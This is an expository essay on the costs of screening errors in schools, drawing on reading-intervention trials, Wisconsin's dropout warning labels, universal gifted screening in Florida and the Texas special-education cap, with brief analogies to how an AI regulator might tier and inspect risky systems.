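| Tier 2 | 58 | 51 stayed, 7 needed Tier 3 | 25 could return to Tier 1, 9 more needed Tier 3 |
| Tier 3 | 23 | All stayed | 4 could return to Tier 2 |

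Of the pupils the September screen left in Tier 1, 19 (about one in ten) qualified for help at the second screening eight weeks later. The first screen may have missed some of them, and others may have fallen behind during the autumn. A school that screened only once a year would have left all 19 in Tier 1 until the following autumn.

Al Otaiba and colleagues argue that few pupils received unnecessary help, partly because everyone who started in Tier 2 or Tier 3 still qualified for help at the second screening. But under their rules a pupil needed two good periods to move down, so nobody could have done so by then. The waiting group provides a better test. In September, 83 of its 261 pupils qualified for Tier 2 or Tier 3, but all of them received only ordinary teaching for the first eight weeks. After those eight weeks, 68 pupils in the group qualified for Tier 2.

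The September screen had probably cleared some of those 68 pupils. If cleared pupils fell behind at the same rate as in the other group, they made up about 19 of the 68, and the other 49 or so came from the 83 who had been flagged. The remaining 34 or so, four in ten of those flagged, had done well enough in ordinary lessons to stay in Tier 1. This is only a rough count of false positives, because the rules for moving up were stricter than the September ones and let a weak reader who was improving quickly stay in Tier 1. On this estimate, waiting spared about 34 pupils eight weeks of extra lessons and delayed help for about 49 who needed it. Of the 68 pupils who moved up to Tier 2, 16 qualified for Tier 3 by the third period, and Al Otaiba and colleagues suspect that these 16 had waited too long.

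So the screen may have placed many pupils in too high a tier, but starting extra support at once still produced better results on average. One likely reason is that a needless placement in Tier 2 added only an hour of lessons a week and did not take pupils out of the main reading lesson.

The benefit of starting extra help at once may have lasted. In *Long-Term Effects of First-Grade Multitier Intervention*, Al Otaiba, Kim and colleagues (2014) found that pupils who had done so still had higher reading comprehension scores at the end of third grade. By then, pupils who had responded easily to extra help were reading as well as those who had never been at risk, but those who had needed sustained help were still behind. Only 278 of the original 522 pupils remained in the study by third grade, and the result could be misleading if different kinds of pupils had left each group. Gains from reading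 help usually shrink with time. *Timing Matters*, a review of research on reading progress, cites a meta-analysis in which the average effect fell from 0.37 standard deviations at the end of the help to 0.22 about eleven months later.

### When extra help went with lower scores

The federal evaluation studied schools that ran their tiers without researchers' help. *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading* (Balu, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) uses data collected from 146 schools in 13 states in the 2011–12 school year. All the schools had used tiers for at least three years and had a fixed cut score for extra help.

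The team could not assign pupils at random, so it used a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil who scores below 40 on an autumn test. Pupils who score 39 and 41 are nearly identical readers, but only the one with 39 gets the help. The researchers plot spring scores against autumn scores, fit one line to the pupils below the cut and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the lines where they reach the cut. If help made no difference, the lines should meet there. The gap therefore estimates

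effect = average of (spring score with help − spring score without help), for pupils whose autumn score is at the cut.

The estimate applies only to borderline pupils, so it doesn't measure the effect of help on a child who scored 15. A school can use it to judge whether raising the cutoff slightly to include more pupils would do good, or whether lowering it would do harm.

In first grade, assignment to Tier 2 or Tier 3 lowered borderline pupils' scores on a broad reading test by 0.17 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a year's learning. On a test of reading single words, the estimate was −0.11, which could have been due to chance. The estimates for second grade (+0.10) and third grade (−0.01) could also have been due to chance.

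These borderline pupils were probably much better readers than most of those who received extra help in the randomised trial. The schools placed 41 per cent of first-graders in Tier 2 or Tier 3 in the autumn, so a pupil at the cut might be only slightly below the middle of the class. In the trial, pupils who qualified for Tier 2 averaged about 78 on a national word-reading test with an average of 100, which puts a typical one among the weakest tenth of readers in the country. The two results are therefore compatible, because extra help could benefit pupils who are far behind and do nothing for those near the cut, or even set them back.

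Balu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the negative result, but they could not test any of them directly. Schools may have flagged the wrong pupils, the extra lessons may not have matched what borderline pupils needed, or those lessons may have fitted poorly with ordinary teaching. Lessons could easily have been mismatched to pupils' needs, because more than 90 per cent of the small groups for below-level readers worked on phonics, the links between letters and sounds, compared with about half of the groups at or above grade level. A borderline pupil in the lower group could have spent time on skills they already had.

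Extra help may also have displaced the main reading lesson. About two-thirds of the schools gave at least some of it during the core reading block. In schools that offered extra help to pupils at all levels, groups below grade level got 155 minutes a week, compared with 160 for the others. For some pupils, then, moving up a tier may have replaced one kind of teaching with another. But giving more of the help outside the core block was not significantly associated with better first-grade results. The estimates for individual schools were very imprecise, so displacement remains possible but has no direct support.

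The effect varied too widely among the 119 schools in the first-grade analysis for a school to predict its own result from the national average. Estimates ranged from −1.18 to +0.53 standard deviations. They were negative in 81 schools and positive in 38, but only 15 of the negative estimates and 4 of the positive ones were statistically significant. No school characteristic that the team examined, including the share of pupils assigned to Tier 2 or Tier 3, explained the variation on the broad reading test.

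Fletcher (2015), in *Evaluation of RTI Practices for Elementary School Reading*, objects to reading the evaluation as evidence against tiers. He argues that it shows how hard schools find it to run them without support. He points out that the researchers relied on schools' own accounts of their practices, and that many pupils just above the cut also received extra help, which weakens the comparison. Help on both sides of the cut would hide a benefit, which is a good reason to distrust an estimate of zero, but it is a less convincing explanation for a negative estimate because it would normally shrink the measured effect without reversing it. Fletcher finds the negative result surprising and sees no obvious explanation.

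### Later studies of pupils near the cut

Better-supported schools have had better results at the cut. Steinle and Capin (2019), in *Evaluating the Effects of Supplemental Reading Intervention Using a Regression Discontinuity Design*, summarise a 2018 study by Coyne and colleagues of four low-achieving schools. Of 678 pupils in first to third grade, about 300 scored below the cut and had small-group lessons of 30 to 40 minutes, four days a week, from November to June. Trained staff, supported by literacy coaches, taught these lessons in addition to ordinary reading lessons. At the cut, the small-group lessons raised scores by 0.39 standard deviations on hearing the separate sounds in words and 0.36 on sounding out written words. Steinle and Capin also cite a 2015 study by Baker and colleagues in which pupils in Tier 2 did better than those given only Tier 1 teaching.

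However, the gains in the four schools were narrow, and Coyne and colleagues found no discernible overall effect on reading fluency or comprehension. The negative federal result came from a broad reading test, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. As in the trial that Pilger Suhr analysed, the lessons improved the practised skills more than reading as a whole.

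The kind of help also matters. *Evaluating Paraeducator-led Reading Interventions in Elementary School* describes a school that applied two cutoffs to its 321 pupils. Those below the lower cutoff were taught by a teaching assistant, and those between the cutoffs had lessons on a computer. The teaching assistants' lessons were significantly more effective. A school that gives borderline pupils the cheaper computer lessons may therefore see little benefit from flagging them.

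A large early gain can disappear. Reading Recovery gives one-to-one lessons to the weakest readers in first grade. In an evaluation by the Consortium for Policy Research in Education (2016), researchers randomly assigned nearly 7,000 pupils in more than 1,200 schools, and those who took part made large gains by the end of the programme. May, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade*, later followed pupils on either side of the programme's cutoff for entry. By third and fourth grade, those who had received the lessons scored about half a grade level below those who had barely missed them, according to Education Week (2022).

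The Reading Recovery Council of North America, in *Revisiting the Recently Reported Longitudinal Study of Reading Recovery*, calls the study's method flawed. Many pupils had also left the study by then. But the reading scholar Timothy Shanahan notes in *How Can Effective Teaching Do Harm?* that about 15,000 remained and that checks made it unlikely that the departures had produced the result. Pupils who missed the programme may have received other help later, and if so, the study compared two kinds of help given at different times. The result would then be a warning against stopping support too soon, since a child who leaves a high tier after a few good months can fall behind again without anyone checking.

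A larger randomised study, the Institute of Education Sciences' *Impact Evaluation of Training in Multi-Tiered Systems of Support for Reading*, could settle some of this. It assigned about 140 schools either to one of two training programmes for running tiers or to their usual practice. The training ended in 2024. The institute, the research arm of the federal education department, paused the study in February 2025 and resumed it that August, but has yet to publish results. The study will test Fletcher's view that schools need support to make tiers work, but it compares whole systems and will not isolate the effect of waiting.

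### Accurate labels in Wisconsin

In all of these studies, the higher tier came with extra teaching. But Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, gave schools only a label for each student. Each year the state estimated every middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student and the school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of about 215,000 eighth-graders to see whether the labels were accurate and whether they helped students.

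The state set its cutoff at a 0.785 chance of graduating on time, with a margin of error of about 0.03. It labelled students high-risk if their estimate plus the margin was below the cutoff, low-risk if their estimate minus the margin was above it, and moderate-risk otherwise. About 11 per cent of students received the high-risk label and 6 per cent the moderate-risk label.

The labels predicted on-time graduation well. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk students. But the low-risk group was so large that it still included many students who did not graduate on time. Among 1,000 students with these rates, about 33 of the 110 labelled high-risk would not graduate on time, along with 10 of the 60 labelled moderate-risk and 25 of the 830 labelled low-risk. About a third of the students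 who needed help would therefore have been labelled low-risk.

The scores also ranked students from different groups inconsistently. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80 per cent, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students scored closer to 0.6. A school working up its list from the lowest score would have reached the White students first, although both groups had the same risk.

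Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels made a difference by comparing students just on either side of each cutoff, the same method the federal reading evaluation used. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the study could not establish that the labels helped, but it did not show that they were useless either. A five-point gain would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

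Weak follow-through is one possible explanation. The state advised schools to prioritize high-risk students, and about two-thirds of districts looked at the scores each year. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never prescribed what schools should do for those students or systematically recorded what help schools gave them. Without such records, nobody can tell whether the help failed or the students never received it.

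Trials of similar systems have found modest effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial in 73 schools in which an early-warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but did not change suspensions or the share of students with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system in this trial also reduced course failure. A year was too short to show whether more students graduated.

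Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual labels. They trained one model on facts about both students and schools, and another on facts about schools and districts alone. Of the 11 per cent of students the fuller model rated riskiest, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of the group chosen by the simpler model. Helping either group would produce about the same number of extra graduates if help adds the same few percentage points to the chances of anyone who is not almost certain to graduate. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which the study could not test because it had no data on particular kinds of help. The researchers acknowledge that choosing by school would also miss struggling students in successful schools.

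A label can do harm even when no help follows. In *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, said that with such a system "you're already labeling them". Interviews cannot show how common or serious this harm is. But most students labeled high-risk graduated on time, so any stigma fell mostly on students who would have succeeded anyway or who succeeded with help.

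### Weighing delay against over-tiering

In these studies, delay did the most harm to children who were clearly behind in September, who are also the easiest to identify. Over-tiering mainly affected children near the cutoff, for whom the evidence of benefit is mixed. A school can therefore shorten the wait for its weakest readers without flagging more pupils. The trial supports doing that, while the federal evaluation gives schools that already place 41 per cent of first-graders in higher tiers reason to be wary of adding more.

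Monitoring pupils near the cutoff for a few weeks could be worth the delay in help, much as a doctor using two thresholds tests doubtful cases before treating them. Al Otaiba and colleagues compared helping all flagged pupils immediately with making them all wait, so their trial does not show how well it would work to help some immediately and monitor the rest. That approach would depend on the school repeating the screening, as the researchers did every eight weeks.

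The harm from over-tiering also depends on what the higher tier takes away. A student placed in a higher tier might miss the main reading lesson. Similarly, an inspection might take an AI developer's safety staff away from more useful work.

The harm from delay is harder to generalize from schools to AI. When a school delays help, the pupil suffers most of the harm, and a parent or teacher may notice and press for action. If a regulator delays escalating a dangerous AI system, the harm may fall on third parties, and the developer avoids the expense of the higher tier in the meantime.

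## Referral before testing in gifted education

Many American programmes for gifted pupils test only the children whom a teacher or parent has nominated, whereas schools that screen for reading problems test every child. If teachers and parents overlook a gifted child, that child never takes the test that could reveal the mistake. An AI regulator uses the same two steps if it examines only the systems that developers declare risky. Parents want a gifted place for their child, while a developer may want to avoid the examination. Yet even with parents seeking places, nominations missed many children in one Florida district. When the district began screening everyone, the share of third-graders in its gifted programme rose from 3.3 to 5.5 per cent, with no change in the IQ required.

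### Why an added gate can only lose children

Nomination is common. McBee, Peters and Miller (2016), in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, cite a survey in which 20 of 33 states said that schools typically identified gifted pupils after a teacher's referral, and 19 said after a parent's. A child then has to pass two gates, the nomination and the test. Among the children who truly qualify,

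share found = share nominated × share of those nominated who pass the test.

Any child who is nominated and then passes the test would also have passed if the whole school had taken it. Nomination can therefore remove qualified children from the final list but cannot add any. The losses build up with each further stage. If three successive stages each let through 90 per cent of the qualified children who reach them, only 73 per cent of qualified children pass all three.

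An extra gate before the test reduces over-tiering, because a child who would have passed by luck may never take it. A second route to the test works the opposite way. If either a parent or a teacher can nominate a child, only one of them needs to notice the child, so sensitivity can only rise.

### A model of nominations

To measure the loss, McBee and colleagues first model a school that tests everyone. They treat each child's test score as a true score plus random error. The test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between children:

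reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

A child truly qualifies if their true score is above the programme's cut score, which the model sets at the 90th percentile. With a reliability of 0.95, about the best such tests achieve, the school finds 84 per cent of the children who truly qualify. The other 16 per cent score below the cut because of measurement error.

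The model then adds a nomination, which has three inputs:

- The reliability of the nomination is the share of the variation in teachers' judgments that reflects real differences between children.
- Its validity is the correlation between those judgments and the scores the children would get on the test. A teacher who nominates the most creative pupils will have low validity if the test measures reasoning.
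- The nomination cut is how able a child must seem before the teacher puts the name forward.

Some teachers fill in a rating scale, which produces a score. The model assumes that teachers who only list names have a rough ranking in mind.

Reliability matters mainly because it limits how closely teachers' ratings can correlate with the test. That correlation and the cutoff for nomination largely determine how many children the school misses. McBee and colleagues consider 0.70 about as high a correlation as one could expect from teachers. At that correlation, if teachers apply the test's standard and nominate only children they place in the top tenth, the school finds 43 per cent of those who qualify. One published rating scale correlates at only 0.48 with the Cognitive Abilities Test, a common test of reasoning. Using that scale with that test, the school finds 28 per cent.

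The fall is steep because teachers' impressions only partly match the test, so the children who would score highest on it tend to look less exceptional to their teachers. If the correlation between the two is 0.70, children who would score at the 95th percentile on the test get an average nomination score at about the 88th. That is below the cut, so teachers would nominate fewer than half of them. If teachers instead nominated every child they considered above average, about 95 per cent of these children would be tested.

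### What a lenient gate costs

The table applies the model to a year group of 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom truly qualify, with a nomination correlation of 0.70.

| Who takes the test | Tests given | Qualified pupils found | Qualified pupils missed | Pupils placed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 | 16 | 16 |
| Top 50% of nomination scores | 500 | 81 | 19 | 14 |
| Top 35% | 350 | 75 | 25 | 11 |
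| Top 20% | 200 | 61 | 39 | 8 |
| Top 10% | 100 | 43 | 57 | 4 |

Loosening a strict gate at first requires few extra tests for each additional child found. Going from the top 10 per cent to the top 20 takes about five, going from the top 35 per cent to the top half takes about 25, and going from the top half to everyone takes nearly 150. A school that can afford to test half its pupils can therefore find almost all the children it would find by testing everyone. It has little reason to test the rest unless the test is very cheap or missing a child has very serious consequences.

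The strictest gate wrongly places 12 fewer pupils than testing everyone does, but it misses 41 more gifted pupils. Leaving aside the cost of testing, it is the better choice only if a wrong placement does more than three times as much harm as a miss. That is unlikely for an after-school club, because a struggling child can leave. It is more plausible when the programme moves children up a grade, because a child who cannot cope has to rejoin their old class.

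Schools could also drop the nomination and give every pupil a cheaper test. McBee and colleagues point out that some group ability tests cost about as much per child as the rating forms teachers fill in. In their model, giving everyone a mediocre test (reliability 0.70) identifies 60 per cent of qualified pupils, more than strict nomination followed by an excellent test. However, 40 per cent of the pupils admitted this way do not truly qualify.

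These figures are model calculations rather than counts of real children. They assume that scores follow a normal distribution and that the school uses a single test. They also treat a child as qualified only if the child's true score on that test is high enough, so they cannot show whether the test measures the right thing. The correlation is the most uncertain input. McBee and colleagues suspect that informal nominations do much worse than published rating scales, but acknowledge that there is no way to know for sure.

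The model also gives every teacher the same cut-off, but real teachers differ in how generously they rate. *Improving Identification Practices in Gifted Education*, from the research centre NCRGE, attributes between 10 and 25 per cent of a pupil's rating to the teacher who gives it. At 25 per cent, a teacher one standard deviation stricter than average turns a 90th-percentile cut-off into roughly a 96th-percentile one. Equally able children in neighbouring classrooms can then have very different chances of taking the test.

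### A Florida district screens every child

The best field evidence comes from *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education* (Card and Giuliano, 2016), a study of one of Florida's largest school districts. State law required an IQ of 130 for gifted status, or 116 for disadvantaged pupils, meaning those who were learning English or received free or reduced-price lunches. Before 2005, parents or teachers referred children for the IQ test. Despite the lower threshold for disadvantaged pupils, only 28 per cent of gifted third-graders were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60 per cent of all third-graders. Thirteen schools had no gifted third-graders.

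In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour in class. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were disadvantaged, became eligible for referral to a district psychologist for an IQ test. Parents and teachers could still nominate children, and the final standard did not change.

Card and Giuliano compared about 40,000 third-graders from the two years before the change with about 38,000 from the two years after. The gifted share rose from 1.4 to 4.3 per cent among disadvantaged pupils and from 5.1 to 6.6 per cent among the others. Gifted rates in the district were already rising, and allowing for that trend cuts the overall rise from 2.2 percentage points to 1.5. A comparison with similar schools elsewhere in Florida, where the share barely changed, gives a rise of 1.6 points. The increase was also far larger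 than in nearly all the other big districts in the state, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Card and Giuliano inferred the characteristics of the children the old system would have missed from how the gifted group changed, because the records do not identify those children individually. About 80 per cent of the newly identified children were disadvantaged. About 46 per cent were Hispanic, compared with 16 per cent of those identified through nominations alone, and 29 per cent had parents whose main language was English, compared with 74 per cent. Girls also seem to have been more common among them, though that difference could be due to chance.

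Among disadvantaged pupils, the newly identified children had almost the same average IQ as those found through nomination, but they scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on state reading and maths tests. Parents and teachers had apparently been looking for good schoolwork rather than what the IQ test measures, so in the model's terms their nominations had low validity. McBee (2016), in *What You Don't Look For, You Won't Find*, also draws on his research on nominations to explain the Florida result.

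Card and Giuliano (2015) report in *Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students*, an earlier version of the study, that parents could skip the district's queue by paying for a private IQ test, which typically cost $700 to $1,000 in 2013. Before universal screening, a fifth of gifted pupils who were not disadvantaged had qualified this way, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of disadvantaged gifted pupils.

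### What happened when the money ran out

The classroom test was quick, but following up on its results took psychologists many hours. Card and Giuliano estimate that district psychologists gave about 1,300 extra IQ tests a year, each lasting around three hours, and that screening added about 300 gifted pupils. That is about 13 hours of a psychologist's time for each additional child.

In 2007 the district cut the overtime budget that paid for this work, and the gifted share fell sharply even though the classroom screening continued. The district suspended the screening in 2010, and by 2011 the share was back to its level before the programme began. The loss of the whole gain suggests that screening had not taught parents and teachers to recognise the children they were missing. The fall after the 2007 cut also shows that universal screening achieves little if nobody pays for the assessments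 it triggers.

Even at full strength, the programme lost children at later stages. Over two years, 3,362 disadvantaged pupils scored high enough on the classroom test to be eligible for referral. About three-quarters of them had taken an IQ test by the end of third grade, and 42 per cent of those tested scored at least 116. If the untested quarter had qualified at the same rate, the district would have found about 360 more. The true number is probably lower, because the untested pupils tended to have lower scores on the classroom test.

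A qualifying IQ did not guarantee a place either, since the final decision also depended on a checklist and the views of parents and teachers. Among pupils who had only just passed the classroom screen and then reached the required IQ, nearly all of the non-disadvantaged pupils entered the programme, compared with only about 60 per cent of the disadvantaged pupils. Higher achievement scores greatly improved a disadvantaged pupil's chance of a place. The preference for good schoolwork that had limited nominations therefore also influenced final placements.

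The district had also set the classroom cut at almost the same level as the IQ requirement, a design that does poorly in the McBee model. A child capable of an IQ of 118 could easily score 112 on the classroom test and never take the IQ test unless someone nominated them. A lower cut would have identified more of these children but required many more three-hour tests. Of the disadvantaged pupils who took an IQ test because they had narrowly cleared the screen, only about a quarter qualified, and the share would probably have been even lower among pupils below the cut.

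### What a missed place costs

Missing a gifted programme appears to do some children considerable harm. Education Next's *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students* presents a 2026 study by Card, Giuliano and the economist Eric Chyn, which followed about 3,500 disadvantaged pupils from the same district whose IQs were close to 116. Like the federal reading evaluation, it compared children just above and just below the cut. Among boys, 74 per cent of those in the programme went to college within a year of finishing high school, compared with 46 per cent of those who just missed it. The boys in the programme also took twice as many advanced courses in high school. For girls, the gain in college entry was small and could have been due to chance.

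The programme had no detectable effect on test scores for either sex, so a district that judged the harm from its misses by later test scores would have found none. The researchers think the programme helped by keeping boys engaged with school and steering them into harder courses. The largest gains were among boys who had said in third grade that they did not much enjoy learning. Only one in ten of them went to college without the programme, compared with three in four with it. These figures come from a small part of the sample, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But teachers are also unlikely to nominate bored boys with middling grades.

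### How much of the gap is referral error

Referral rates differ widely between groups. A 2006 study found that schools in Georgia referred 14.7 per cent of White pupils for gifted assessment, 4.6 per cent of Hispanic pupils and 3.3 per cent of Black pupils. These figures alone cannot show that the nominators were biased, because the groups may have differed in the share of children who would have passed the test.

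Dixson, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *The (Conference) Room Where it Happens*, argue that much of the gap in gifted education reflects earlier inequality. They say poverty and discrimination leave some children with fewer chances to develop the skills that the tests measure, so fewer of them qualify even when the procedure is fair. Their working paper cites a 2019 study of three states. When researchers compared pupils with similar achievement, the gap between richer and poorer pupils disappeared in two states and fell by 47 per cent in the third.

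Dixson and colleagues then examined more than 25,000 second-graders in a large district that already tested everyone. Children qualified for review through a high score on either of two ability tests, a high rating from a teacher, or a nomination. A committee decided who was eligible. About 30 per cent of the district's pupils came from low-income families, but only 10 per cent of those found eligible did.

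Lower test scores and teacher ratings accounted for all of that shortfall. Among pupils with similar scores and ratings, those from low-income families were at least as likely as the others to be found eligible. But their odds of reaching the committee were 29 per cent lower. Hispanic pupils' odds of reaching it were 24 per cent lower than those of Asian American pupils, while Black pupils' odds were higher. Dixson and colleagues attribute the lower odds to nominations, which supplied about 60 per cent of the children under review. Once under review, Black pupils had more than five times the odds of being found eligible compared with Asian American pupils who had similar scores, and Hispanic pupils had about three times the odds. Dixson and colleagues suggest that the committee members, who knew each child's race, may have been trying to make the programme more representative.

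The study probably understates bias among teachers. It compares children with the same teacher ratings, so if teachers rate poorer children too low, that error is counted as a real difference between the children. It also covers only one district, which has long tried to make its programme fairer and where referral errors may be smaller than elsewhere. Still, the gaps between groups were at least as large on the non-verbal tests as on teachers' ratings, which is hard to explain if teachers' prejudice is the main cause.

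The Florida results are consistent with both explanations. Universal screening found hundreds of children who already met the district's rules but whom nominations had missed, which is referral error. However, those rules set a lower threshold for disadvantaged pupils. Only a fifth of the disadvantaged children whom screening added had an IQ of 130 or more, so the rest would not have qualified under a single threshold of 130, even if every child had taken the IQ test.

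## The Texas limit on special education places

The Florida district kept its IQ requirement fixed and let the number of gifted pupils vary. Texas did the opposite with special education, which is the extra teaching, therapy and classroom adjustments that schools provide for children with disabilities. In 2004 the state set a target of 8.5 per cent for the share of each district's pupils in special education, when the statewide share was nearly 12 per cent. By 2016 the statewide share had fallen almost to 8.5 per cent, and in 2018 the federal government found that Texas had broken disability law.

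### From a target to a limit

Since 1975 federal law has required public schools to serve every eligible child with a disability. But special education costs about twice as much per pupil as ordinary teaching, and states and districts pay most of the difference. The Houston Chronicle's *Denied* (2016) reports that the Texas Education Agency, which oversees the state's schools, chose the target while facing a $1.1 billion budget cut, and that no research supported the figure. Disability Scoop (2016), which republished the investigation, quotes one of the four officials who set the target as saying they had started from the statewide average. When the reporter reminded her that the average was nearly 12 per cent, she said the target was "a little bit of a reach".

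The target was one item on an annual scorecard. In 2016 a district got the best score, 0, if no more than 8.5 per cent of its pupils were in special education, and the worst, 3, if more than 15 per cent were. A district could not get a worse score on this item for serving too few pupils. Dallas, at 6.9 per cent, defended its record by saying it was within the state's acceptable range of 0 to 8.5 per cent.

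Most districts faced only mild penalties. The agency told federal investigators that only a score of 3 had ever triggered state intervention by itself (U.S. Department of Education, 2018). Yet more than 96 per cent of districts reduced their special education rates. *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education* (Ballis and Heath, 2021) notes that only 9 per cent of districts met the enrolment target when it began, while nearly all met or almost met the scorecard's standards for pupils' results and behaviour. Cutting special education enrolment was therefore the obvious way for most districts to improve their scores.

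Between 2003–04 and 2016–17, the number of Texas pupils in special education fell from 509,401 to 477,281, although total enrollment grew by about a million. If the share had stayed the same, about 153,000 more children would have been in special education in 2016–17. The Chronicle's estimate of 250,000 is higher because it compares Texas with the national rate, which was already above the Texas rate before the target existed.

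### Fitting assessments to the places

Normally a school sets a standard of need, and the number of children who meet it determines the size of the higher tier. Under a quota, the size comes first and the standard has to move. This limits sensitivity even if every assessment is perfect:

highest possible sensitivity = places available / pupils who need a place.

Suppose 120 of a district's 1,000 pupils need special education and it has 85 places. Even a perfect evaluator would leave out 35 pupils who need it, for a sensitivity of 71 per cent. If 10 of the places went to pupils who did not need them, sensitivity would fall to 62.5 per cent. In a district with the same number of places but 150 pupils in need, sensitivity could be at most 57 per cent, so applying the same quota everywhere excludes the largest share of pupils in need where need is greatest.

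A quota also prevents some over-tiering, and could do more good than harm if many existing placements were unnecessary. Nobody knows the true base rate in Texas, because experts don't agree on how many children need special education. But the federal investigators found no evidence of improper referrals or placements in the districts that had planned to cut their special education numbers.

Districts mostly met the target by making evaluations harder to get. Disability Scoop describes one district that required teachers to hold three meetings with colleagues before requesting an evaluation, and another that moved the request forms to its central office. Austin set up a panel to review requests, and evaluations fell by 52 per cent in two years. Gatesville told the state in 2010 that "no referral may proceed without documentation that RTI has been fully implemented", which made the tiers of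 reading support a precondition for referral. Because these obstacles came before the evaluation, districts seldom had to find that a child was eligible and then refuse a place.

Schools also moved children into a cheaper category, Section 504, which is part of a federal law against disability discrimination. It entitles pupils to adjustments such as extra time in tests, but schools rarely used it to provide specialist teaching. The number of Texan pupils in this category rose from 55,434 in 2004 to 132,078 in 2011–12. Some of the rise may have been legitimate, because Congress broadened the definition of disability in 2008. But investigators found that schools sometimes failed to evaluate pupils for special education because these pupils already had Section 504 support, even when staff suspected they needed more.

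The state agency denied having a cap and credited better teaching for the falling numbers. Better teaching could explain part of the drop in learning disabilities, but schools across the country were using the same methods without a similar decline. The Chronicle also found that Texas schools were serving fewer children with hearing and visual impairments, which teaching does not prevent.

An overseer with too few places can keep its misses visible by assessing need first and keeping a waiting list. An AI regulator that can inspect 80 systems but has flagged 170 could publish the backlog of 90. If it instead tightened its questionnaire until it flagged only 80, the backlog would disappear from its records, but the dangerous systems among those 90 would still be in use.

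### How the limit ended

The advocacy group Disability Rights Texas noticed that special education was shrinking while school enrolment grew rapidly, and traced the decline to the scorecard. The group's *Denied No More* (2026) says that few people outside administrative circles knew about the target, which the state had published deep inside a little-known official journal. Some teachers and administrators who knew of it thought it was national policy or had scientific support.

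Federal officials had also reviewed the scorecard, including its special education measures, in 2006 and 2011. They did not examine whether the target was reducing enrolment until after the Chronicle published its investigation in September 2016. The state agency dropped the target that November, according to Disability Scoop's *Special Ed Enrollment Surges In Texas*, and in May 2017 a new state law banned any measure of that kind.

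Federal staff held public meetings across Texas and visited twelve districts. One superintendent told them he "leans on the administrators" when special education numbers are too high, because the school board leans on him. In January 2018 the department concluded that the target had caused the statewide decline. It also found that Texas had failed to identify and evaluate all children with disabilities, to make a suitable free education available to them, and to supervise its districts properly. It ordered the state to plan how districts would find the children they should have evaluated and consider whether those found eligible late needed additional services.

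The share of pupils in special education did not return to 11.7 per cent, about its level before the target, until 2021–22, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Special Education Enrollment*. A six-year-old whom a school turned away in 2016 would have been eleven or twelve by then. The share has since reached 16.6 per cent, according to slides from the agency. This figure is a poor measure of how many children the limit excluded, partly because the state has also changed how schools identify dyslexia. Texas now pays schools $1,000 for each initial evaluation, whatever the result, which helps remove the financial reason to avoid assessing a child.

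### What happened to pupils who lost their places

Ballis and Heath compared pupils across districts that the target put under different amounts of pressure. Comparing pupils who left special education with those who stayed would have been misleading, because pupils often leave when they are doing well. The study followed 227,555 Texan pupils who were in special education in fifth grade, at about age ten or eleven, between 1999–2000 and 2004–05. Schools had placed all of them before the target took effect, so changes in who was placed could not distort the results.

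Their measure of exposure was

exposure = percentage points by which the district exceeded 8.5 per cent × share of the years from fifth to ninth grade that the pupil spent under the target.

They then tested whether younger year groups, which spent longer under the target, fared worse than older ones, and whether the difference was larger in districts further above 8.5 per cent. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that high-enrolment and low-enrolment districts would have followed similar trends without the target. Trends did not diverge in this way for pupils too old to be much affected by the target, which supports the assumption. The table gives the results for a pupil exposed throughout those years in the average district, which was 4.5 points above the target.

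| Outcome | Average among the pupils studied | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of special education by ninth grade | 27.5% | +3.7 | 13% more likely |
| Finished high school | 71.8% | −2.0 | 2.7% less likely |
| Enrolled in college | 32.7% | −1.2 | 3.6% less likely |

Most of the removals and harm were among pupils with learning disabilities and other conditions that leave schools more discretion. Pupils with physical or severe cognitive disabilities were no more likely to lose their places, and their education did not suffer measurably. Low-income pupils lost places more often than others, perhaps because their parents were less able to challenge the school.

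These results come only from children who already had places before the target took effect. Many other children affected by the limit never got a place. The effect on them may have been smaller, because they had not come to rely on the help, or larger, because they missed all of it.

### How much harm each removal did

The averages include many pupils who kept their places. Ballis and Heath estimated the effect on pupils who lost their places because of the target by dividing the fall in graduation by the rise in removals. For every 1,000 pupils with milder conditions who spent most of the day in ordinary classrooms, the target led to about 43 extra removals and 22 fewer graduates. If all the harm fell on those 43, removal lowered their chance of finishing high school by 51.9 percentage points and their chance of enrolling in college by 37.9 points.

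These estimates are very imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 16 to 88 points for high school and about 3 to 73 for college. They also assume that the target harmed pupils only by removing them from special education.

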